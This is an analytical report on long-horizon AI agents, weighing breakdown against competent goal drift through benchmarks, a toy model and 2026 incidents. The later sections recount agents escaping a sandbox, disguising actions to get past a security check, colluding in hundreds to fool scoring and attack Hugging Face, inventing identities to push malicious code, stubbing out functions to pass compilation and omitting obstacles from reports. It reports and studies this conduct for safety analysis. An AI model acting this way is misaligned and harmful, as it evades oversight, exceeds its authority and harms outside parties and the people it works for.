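The paper does not directly establish whether length itself causes failures to scatter, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not investigate the mechanism. One of their experiments gives some evidence against the idea that longer reasoning causes scatter by itself. They gave models larger reasoning budgets, the closest they came to changing length deliberately. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, when it should have risen if longer reasoning alone caused scatter. The researchers suggest that models with more room to reason may backtrack and correct themselves more. They ran no comparable test on the number of actions an agent takes, so the association between more actions and more scatter is well supported, but its cause is unknown.

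### Mixed results on model size

The evidence on intelligence, the subject of Sohl-Dickstein's theory, is weaker. The researchers compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, grouping the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend there was noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

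The abstract mentions that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM called this selective, because in most of the experiments error-incoherence fell or stayed the same as models got larger. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. RobertM had at first claimed that it fell in almost every experiment, but withdrew this after another user, David Johnston, pointed out that comparisons between the leading models showed no clear pattern.

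One author replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments. The paper summarizes three kinds of evidence, and in two of them the more intelligent systems were clearly more incoherent. But one of those two is the 2023 survey, which the paper reports again, and the other is an experiment with tiny models on an artificial problem. The third, the only one that measured working language models, gave mixed results. RobertM therefore seems closer to the truth about the headline, while the paper's more modest conclusion, that greater size does not reliably make errors more consistent, fits all the data. The blog post now calls the relationship inconsistent.

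The artificial problem resembles a long run. Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was a four-dimensional bowl, much steeper in some directions than in others. The training data came from 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. In the test, each model took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, beginning each step where the previous one ended.

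As in imitation learning generally, the models had to work from the results of their own inaccurate steps. Error-incoherence rose along the paths for every model. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

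RobertM denied that this bears on misalignment, because the smaller models lacked the ability to hit the target and had no inclination towards a different one. Johnston thought the faster fall in bias was at least some evidence that models learn the right target first, and criticised RobertM for not engaging with it. A further limitation is that the models always produced their most likely output, so the same starting point always led to the same path. The variance in this experiment is therefore between starting points, whereas on the benchmarks it is between repeated attempts at the same question.

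The smaller models came closest to breaking down but scored as more coherent than the larger ones, which makes it harder to treat scatter as a sign of breakdown. After a certain number of steps, the smaller models could no longer follow the right path and stalled. Stalling reduced their variance, and their error-incoherence levelled off below that of the larger models.

### Averaging away the scatter

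If errors vary from one attempt to the next, combining several attempts should remove much of the error. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer every GPQA question 320 times and averaged the probabilities across groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected from statistical theory, and bias stayed the same.

For a hypothetical model with a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.20, error-incoherence is 0.8. Averaging four attempts reduces the variance to 0.05 and error-incoherence to 0.5. Averaging sixteen reduces them to 0.0125 and 0.2. Total error then falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, and four-fifths of the remaining error comes from the mistake the model makes consistently.

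This works for questions because unused answers can be discarded without consequence. An agent usually can't send an email sixteen times and average the results, and the paper acknowledges that actions in the world are often irreversible. People who deploy agents can still compare several plans before an agent carries one out, or run copies of an agent in isolated environments and keep one result. These methods would remove some accidents, but voting would still select a wrong step that appears in most of the copies.

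### The make-up of errors and their number

Error-incoherence doesn't depend on how often a model fails or how much harm a failure does. RobertM gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, and RobertM asked why that should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue goals contrary to human interests.

The authors replied that they set out to measure the composition of errors separately from their frequency, and they edited the blog post to make this explicit throughout. The distinction is sound, and it affects how to read the results. Suppose a model fails 40% of the time with an error-incoherence of 0.5, and its successor fails 1% of the time with an error-incoherence of 0.9. The incoherence ratio has risen, but the consistent part of the error has dropped from 0.2 to 0.001 and the scattered part from 0.2 to 0.009.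 A better model's errors may therefore be more incoherent even though the model is safer in both respects, and the ratio alone cannot show whether this has happened.

An author also argued that RobertM's imaginary model would be a good one to have. If it pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, that goal would differ between copies and change over time. The data give some support to the claim about copies but almost none to the claim about time, because the study compares the outcomes of separate attempts. It doesn't follow one agent to see whether its goal changes between the hundredth action and the thousandth.

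Johnston offered a better argument for why scatter might matter. A highly capable AI with the wrong goal would generally know the best way to reach that goal and take it each time, so its failures would be consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that competence has not outpaced alignment. He added that a system that picked a new goal at random each time would probably also lose track of its goal from one day to the next, and would flounder. But he still considered the paper "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be confused more often than it schemes.

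RobertM's main example against this inference was a deceptive AI, which behaves well in tests while waiting for a chance to act differently. The authors replied that such an AI fits their framework, because it would consistently produce an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true once the AI acts, but during the tests it would have no consistent error to measure, and any small mistakes would look like noise. Neither side resolves this difficulty, which affects most behavioural tests.

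### Training for long, consistent work

Hägele and colleagues also gave a general reason to expect incoherence. They described a language model as a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step according to a rule. Only a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal, so the researchers would not expect an AI to behave as an optimiser unless considerable effort went into making it one.

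The critique's response, which RobertM took from Claude Opus 4.5, is that the same holds for systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic. Developers train systems rather than pick them at random, and AI companies are putting considerable effort into building systems that can solve very hard problems over long periods. An author accepted the comparison and said it illustrated the point that developers have to work hard for every useful property.

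The companies are trying to make models fail less often, but the author thinks they are not trying to influence whether the remaining failures are consistent or scattered, so training for long work doesn't settle what those failures will look like. This is a fair point about the ratio of consistent to scattered failures, but it gives no reason to rely on agents breaking down. Training that makes agents fail less often also helps more of them keep working through a long task, whatever happens to the ratio.

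The paper itself identifies a case in which consistent errors would predominate. It divides bias into two parts, one from a model missing its training objective and the other from that objective differing from what the developers intended. The researchers believe the objectives in their benchmarks were sound, so the second part was negligible. Where the objective is flawed, they worry that the second part would come to dominate as models improve, because training removes the other errors but not the flaw. For instance, an agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them, and would then do so skilfully and repeatedly. The researchers therefore want more work on reward hacking and badly chosen training goals.

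### What scatter between runs leaves open

Scatter between runs doesn't establish the optimist's third premise, that the agent breaks down within a run, because each run could competently pursue a different wrong goal. In the server case, one run might take the administrator's password, another might move the firm's logs to an outside storage service, and a third might switch off the program that checks for free space. The outcomes would be very inconsistent, even though the agent carried out a plan in each run.

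The paper's results would look much the same whether long runs went wrong through confusion or through competent choices that happened to differ. To tell these apart, researchers would have to examine what happened in each failed run, as the studies of marked mistakes and goal drift did. Those studies found both stuck agents and agents that worked steadily towards the wrong goal.

Scattered failures are a reason to worry less about one kind of danger, the slow, cumulative harm that many copies of an agent could do. If a thousand copies all leaned towards the same wrong goal, their separate actions could add up, and each copy could build on what the others had done. Copies that err in different directions are less likely to reinforce one another, provided that they can't communicate and settle on a common plan.

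When a single run can do harm, scattered failures are worse in one respect, because they are harder to find in advance. Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherence to be obvious at every stage of development. Frequent incoherence would be, but testing can miss rare failures. If an agent does something damaging in one run out of a thousand, 30 test runs have only a 3% chance of including it. A company that then starts 100,000 runs should expect about a hundred such failures.

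## The argument that more reliable agents will drift competently

If a hundred of a company's 100,000 runs go off course, the damage depends on what those hundred agents can still do. Agents that soon get stuck will waste some computing time and perhaps break a few things. The argument against the optimists is that better agents will get stuck less often, so some that go off course will work effectively for a long time on something nobody asked for.

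### Why reliability might keep a drifting run going

The argument has four steps:

1. Developers train agents to notice errors, recover from them and persist, because long tasks require it.
2. These skills serve whatever goal the agent is pursuing at the time.
3. In some long runs, the goal shifts or the agent drops one of its constraints.
4. The skills then keep the run going where a less reliable agent would have broken down.

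The growth of time horizons supports the first step. In the trading experiments, agents took up a competing goal from emails or from earlier parts of the run, which supports the third step. The fourth follows if the others hold.

The second step is the least certain. It looks plausible in the server case, because searching configuration files and trying a login work the same way whether or not the agent has permission. But an agent's ability to recover may depend on its surroundings. The software agents that Rahman and colleagues studied missed most of their own first mistakes and probably recovered because tests failed. An agent that has drifted to another goal may have no tests for that goal. It would still get some feedback, since a login either works or doesn't, so its skills should carry over best to goals with quick, visible results.

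The argument is that as agents become more reliable, fewer drifting runs will end early, not that reliability causes drift. It doesn't require an agent to deceive anyone or plan anything in advance.

### The same training could reduce drift

An optimist can answer that training for long tasks should also teach agents to stick to their instructions. An agent that forgets half of what its user asked for will usually fail, so developers who reward success also reward remembering the request. Drift should then become rarer as agents improve. In the trading experiments, newer models given a very explicit instruction showed almost no drift under pressure.

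OpenAI has reported a larger improvement. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it is authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did.

This is good evidence that a more capable model can drift less. It doesn't show that the rate is zero in ordinary use, because even 300 trials without a violation would be compatible with a true rate of 1%. OpenAI also designed the test around a kind of failure it already knew about, and other kinds may not have declined as much.

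Later models didn't clearly continue the improvement. OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores amount to falling behind, because the tests are becoming more misleading and the challenge is growing. Leaving out obstacles makes goal drift harder for a supervisor to spot, though it isn't itself drift.

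Drift might fall more slowly than breakdown because training by reward can only correct what the reward detects. A failed command usually returns an error message, but nothing happens when an agent oversteps a limit that no software enforces. If the scoring program in the server case passes an agent that takes the administrator's password, training will make the agent more likely to take it again.

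### Breakdown and drift in numbers

A small model illustrates how much depends on the rates of breakdown and drift. The model was made for this report, and its numbers are invented rather than estimated from any real agent. At each step, an agent still pursuing its instructed goal has a chance b of breaking down and a chance d of drifting to another goal. After drifting, it has the same chance b of breaking down at each step, and only a breakdown ends the run.

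Drift comes before breakdown in a share d/(d + b) of runs, and a drifted agent then works for 1/b steps on average. Across all runs, the expected number of competent steps after drift is therefore

d/(d + b) × 1/b.

With b = 0.01 and d = 0.0001, about 1% of runs drift, and each of those continues for about 100 steps after drifting, an average of one such step per run. The table shows what happens when developers reduce one or both rates, and when they also stop every run after 1,000 steps.

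| | b | d | Competent steps after drift, no limit | With a limit of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Breakdown cut a hundredfold | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 45 |
| Both cut a hundredfold | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 99 | 0.5 |

If agents break down less often but drift just as often, the counter-claim is right by a wide margin. In that case, half of all runs drift, and those runs continue for another 10,000 steps on average.

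If both rates fall equally and runs have no limit, the average still rises from 1 to 99. The share of work done after drift stays at 1%, because runs are also a hundred times as long, but that work comes in fewer, longer stretches. A million steps of work initially include about a hundred drifted stretches of 100 steps each. After both rates fall, they include a single stretch of about 10,000 steps. An agent can carry out a much larger project in 10,000 uninterrupted steps than in 100.

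The limit changes the result because, as breakdown used to, it ends runs whether or not they have drifted. With a limit of 1,000 steps, cutting both rates reduces the average amount of drifted work per run. If people then raise the limit to 10,000 steps, that average goes from 0.5 to about 26. Runs up to ten times as long contain more than fifty times as much drifted work because drift has more chances to begin and more time to continue.

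The outcome therefore depends on whether drift falls as fast as breakdown and whether people lengthen runs as agents improve. They probably will lengthen them, because long unattended work is one of the main uses of a reliable agent, and OpenAI's researchers were already giving agents more ambitious tasks in 2026. Without a limit on run length, the amount of drifted work per run would grow even if both rates fell equally fast. To prevent that, the drift rate would have to fall roughly with the square of the breakdown rate, b, so a hundredfold cut in b would require a ten-thousandfold cut in drift.

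The model makes several simplifications that could change these results. Its agents never return to their instructed goal. If a drifted agent had a 1% chance of returning at each step, the 5,000 steps in the second row would fall to about 98, almost the same benefit as cutting drift a hundredfold. The model also assumes that the two rates are constant and unrelated, although an agent that has lost part of its record may be more likely both to drift and to break down. It leaves out human supervision, and it counts steps rather than harm, so 5,000 steps spent tidying files count as worse than a single step that deletes a database.

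It also assumes that drift doesn't make breakdown more likely, which the optimist's second premise denies. If unfamiliar situations reduced a drifted agent's competence enough to make it a hundred times as likely to break down at each step, the 5,000 steps would become 50.

### Games with unknown rules

The most direct test of competence in unfamiliar settings is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games that AI systems play without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the test in March. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It must experiment to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

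The designers also tried to make the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers included it only if at least two of them completed it on first sight.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a person completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a actions, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, capped slightly above 100% to allow a small bonus for beating the human figure. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so an agent that completed only the first of five levels in every game, in as many actions as a person, would score just under 7%.

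| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

In March the second premise held up well. Even the best agents made almost no progress, although they could see the games and operate the controls. When researchers gave Opus 4.6 a strategy built by hand around a few of the public games, it scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another. It could carry out a strategy people had worked out but couldn't find one itself.

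Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the two GPT-6 Astra scores in the table. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can remember. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses long histories into summaries.

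OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard harness at maximum effort.

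These settings make it misleading to compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many people did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. But the better memory isn't a trick that makes the games easier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use and that weren't developed for the benchmark. Some of what looked like incompetence in unfamiliar games was forgetting, which people can reduce without changing the model.

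The way the agents improved also counts against the second premise. Once the best systems worked out a game's rules, they generally played about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than a person even in games they could solve. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This suggests that unfamiliar rules can stop an agent from getting started without necessarily making it inefficient once it understands them.

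The scores probably overstate how well agents handle entirely new situations, though. Claude Opus 5 was the first model that Anthropic developed after the benchmark's format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that the company may have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. It scored lower than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out even later.

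*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the Provider Adapter by December. The winning entry in a separate competition for systems that can run offline scored 72.56%.

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on unfamiliar rules and goals, which is the harder kind of novelty because the individual steps are unfamiliar too. But its environments are small and closed, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. An agent that has drifted on a company's network would face changing systems, other people and actions it can't undo. The results show that unfamiliar rules no longer reliably hold agents back, but they don't establish that agents would cope equally well on a company's network.

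### A large project made of familiar steps

In May 2026, agents translated Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's developers wanted to move to Rust because it prevents many common memory errors. The Zig code had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

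Jarred Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so he has an interest in the result. Still, his account of what went wrong is fairly detailed. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms, some with more than a million separate checks, but it introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

Sumner used about 50 automated workflows, which divided the project into small pieces and ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once, so no single agent worked for all 11 days. One copy wrote each piece and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. Another copy then applied their corrections. At one stage, the agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors this way.

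Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and had to intervene. About two minutes into the full translation, the agents began disrupting one another's unfinished work with version-control commands, so he changed the workflow to forbid those commands. Later, when he wanted every part of the code to compile, the agents replaced functions that produced errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify such workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

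The placeholders resemble competent drift on a small scale. The agents still worked well enough to find an efficient way to satisfy the wording of an instruction while defeating its purpose. They might have gone on much longer if nobody had been reading their output. But the episode also shows that drift can be easy to correct when a person notices it early and one change to the instructions reaches every agent.

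Nobody had translated Bun into Rust before, but most of the steps, such as translating a file or fixing a compiler error, were familiar, and existing tests showed whether the result worked. The port is therefore strong evidence that this kind of novelty doesn't make agents incompetent. It is weaker evidence about how long one agent can drift, because giving small tasks to fresh copies of the agent works much like the step limit in the model.

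Most of the 19 faults came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the agents put a necessary function call inside a Rust check that the compiler removes from the released version, so the code worked during development and failed after release. These faults support the second premise to some extent, since they show that agents can err in an unfamiliar situation because it looks familiar. But they were isolated errors in a working program and didn't cause the project to break down.

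### Research without a clear test of success

Bun's agents could check their work against about 60,000 tests, but a researcher usually has no such test for whether an idea is worth pursuing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer matches what the model was designed for. The agents couldn't look up the findings because they weren't public.

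The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the two papers as conference reviewers and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents nevertheless did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators what would happen, and 9 of the 11 who answered expected the agents to end up in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. The optimist predicts almost exactly this breakdown, but it didn't happen. The only obstacle the agents couldn't overcome was a fault in OpenClaw, the software that ran them, which the researchers had to repair.

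The agents' judgement failed. They started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those of the original authors, but rejected them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one, although it had 110 hours left before the original deadline. It concluded that no method of the kind it wanted could work, which one reviewer called a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

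The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and a reviewer built into the set-up never recommended acceptance. It warned them about many of the problems that the human experts later criticized. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They also spent less than half of the money for running the model.

The agents also increasingly ignored their instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and the agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore but later disregarded them. One agent never used a paid reviewing tool that the researchers had told it to use. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to the agents' records being condensed during the run, which can lose instructions and other details. The fault in OpenClaw also forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and each restart lost some context. The fault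 probably wasn't the main cause, because both runs failed in similar ways despite the different number of restarts.

Of these three cases, this one comes closest to supporting the counter-claim. The agents kept working for six days while following their instructions less closely, so in these runs the training that prevented breakdown hadn't prevented drift to the same degree. But the drift was mild. The agents ignored a page limit, which is much less serious than taking up a different goal. The researchers found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

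The study has limits. It covers only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same failures, although that agent spent its entire budget in about two days. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

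The second premise is most plausible in this kind of setting, where the agent has to decide what is worth doing and gets no feedback on whether it is right. An agent that drops its ambitious ideas within hours and can't replace them would probably do badly at any large, open-ended plan, including a harmful one. But many harmful actions are more like the engineering. Logging in with someone else's password or copying a database produces a clear result within seconds, and an agent can keep trying until it succeeds. Poor judgement wouldn't necessarily stop it, and an agent that rarely reconsiders its approach may also be slow to notice that it has stopped following its instructions.

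## 2026: agents that left their instructions and kept working well

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and the British government reported agents that had crossed limits much more serious than a page limit and gone on working effectively. One published results it had been told to share only inside its own company, hundreds attacked another company, and one tried to trick a real programmer into accepting malicious code. The optimist reply predicts that agents this far off course will mostly break down, and these didn't. But that reply is about drift, and an agent can break a rule without drifting.

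### A model that no longer gave up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work unaided for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only on Slack. The contest's instructions tell participants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. To do so, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran.

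Earlier models found no way out and gave up on the GitHub submission. According to OpenAI, they stopped and returned to the user when they met such a limit, while the new model often kept trying. This is unusually direct evidence that greater persistence can remove a check on unwanted conduct, though OpenAI doesn't say how often models of either generation kept trying. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but its effects outlasted the run, since other contestants had already seen it and six later record entries cite it.

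In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to obtain them. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was doing. It didn't hide this from the user and explained in its comments that it was avoiding the check. OpenAI points out that each step in such a run can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the result.

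OpenAI paused internal use of the model, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed low in severity. One of the missed actions looks more like a breakdown than a clever violation. Every command the model gave was hanging, so it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill, and only a timeout prevented this.

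### Seven hundred agents against one company

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much larger. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining it for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

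In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent was told to use only one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack were copies of a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the filters that normally block hacking.

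On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but this one had noticed that it could leave messages for others, and it asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined in.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed a scoring program would check their transcripts to see how they got the flags. So they spent days trying to fool this check, such as by building easier versions of the target programs and finding ways to falsify their records. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, which others divided up further. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their runs but would give the others information.

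The attack grew out of this work, as agents hoped that private data at Hugging Face would reveal more about the scoring. They gained access to its servers on 11 July and had spread through much of its infrastructure by early the next morning. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their peers.

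The agents had acted on the false belief that OpenAI checked the transcripts. Any of them could have earned a perfect score by submitting its flag. They also never found a general way to fool the check they imagined. Many of them, including every main coordinator of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

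### Unrequested attacks in British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found similar conduct in its evaluations later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents had to solve a security challenge by attacking a simulated network. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, but didn't tell them what else they could or couldn't do there. It also switched off the developers' hacking filters.

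In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI's figures give the following breakdown by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained attempt by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence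 of harm. The runs weren't entirely independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left behind.

AISI gives several causes for why agents went out of bounds. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it as intended.

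In September, AISI tested OpenAI models for the same kind of conduct in a simulation that could not affect real people or systems, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The first two percentages would match 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If each model had 48 runs, Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 43%, though chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap between the models.

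Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra justified its actions by claiming they were harmless or that nobody had forbidden them. According to AISI, the test's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour.

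### Reports from the autumn

OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when Punto Informatico reported AISI's September results. The article links the decision to concern that current safeguards may not be enough for future models. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That describes the same kind of failure as in the AISI tests, but without tasks, run counts or transcripts, readers can't tell whether the model drifted.

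A test in December measured how long agents can keep up this kind of work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built without planning a route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached their assigned goal in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run time was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. AISI found that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and repaired their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its earlier simulated networks.

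The December test bears on the optimist's second premise, that competence falls in unfamiliar situations. The agents worked effectively for many hours on a network they had never seen, with no set procedure to follow. The test isn't a case of drift or of a scope violation, because no agent had to break its instructions. The conditions were also favourable, because the network was small, no human defenders responded to the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended.

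### Whether the agents drifted

Most of these agents kept the goal they started with, which counts against calling their conduct goal drift. The Mythos 5 agent that invented false identities was still trying to solve its challenge. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name fits agents that do what a person asked by means the person would have refused. An agent can decide to use forbidden means in its first few minutes, without first making a series of small departures from its instructions. The calculations about a thousand slightly unusual actions don't apply to such an agent.

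AISI's September test is even less suited to detecting drift. According to Punto Informatico, Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the unauthorised attack. The test therefore shows what Astra does when the permitted routes seem to have failed from the start, but not how often it would get into that situation by itself.

The GitHub case is harder to classify. The model had two conflicting instructions and may have followed the wrong one, or it may have lost track of the instruction about Slack during a long run, which would count as drift. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. These findings are good evidence that agents can lose a constraint while keeping their skills, but OpenAI doesn't connect them to the GitHub submission.

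The Hugging Face attack most resembles the drift that people originally worried about. The agent that started the message board first worked on its task, then decided the task was impossible, looked for a way to cheat and asked others for help. The group then studied the scoring and eventually attacked an outside company to learn more about the scoring. Each stage led to the next, and hundreds of agents ended up in a situation that OpenAI hadn't foreseen.

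Some of the agents' goals may have shifted too. An agent that risks its own run to help others appears to have stopped pursuing its assigned task, but some of these agents believed they had nothing to lose because the check they imagined would disqualify them anyway. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that agents had been trained to work together in certain cases, so they may have mistaken requests on the message board for legitimate instructions, much as agents in the trading experiments adopted goals from emails.

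The false belief about the scoring was an error that built up. It began with a misreading of how OpenAI would use the benchmark, spread from agent to agent and shaped most of their later work. The error seems to have kept the agents working, whereas the optimist expects such errors to end in breakdown. Agents that knew the truth could have submitted their flags and finished. They would still have cheated, but would have had no reason to look for clues at Hugging Face.

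### Rare events under permissive conditions

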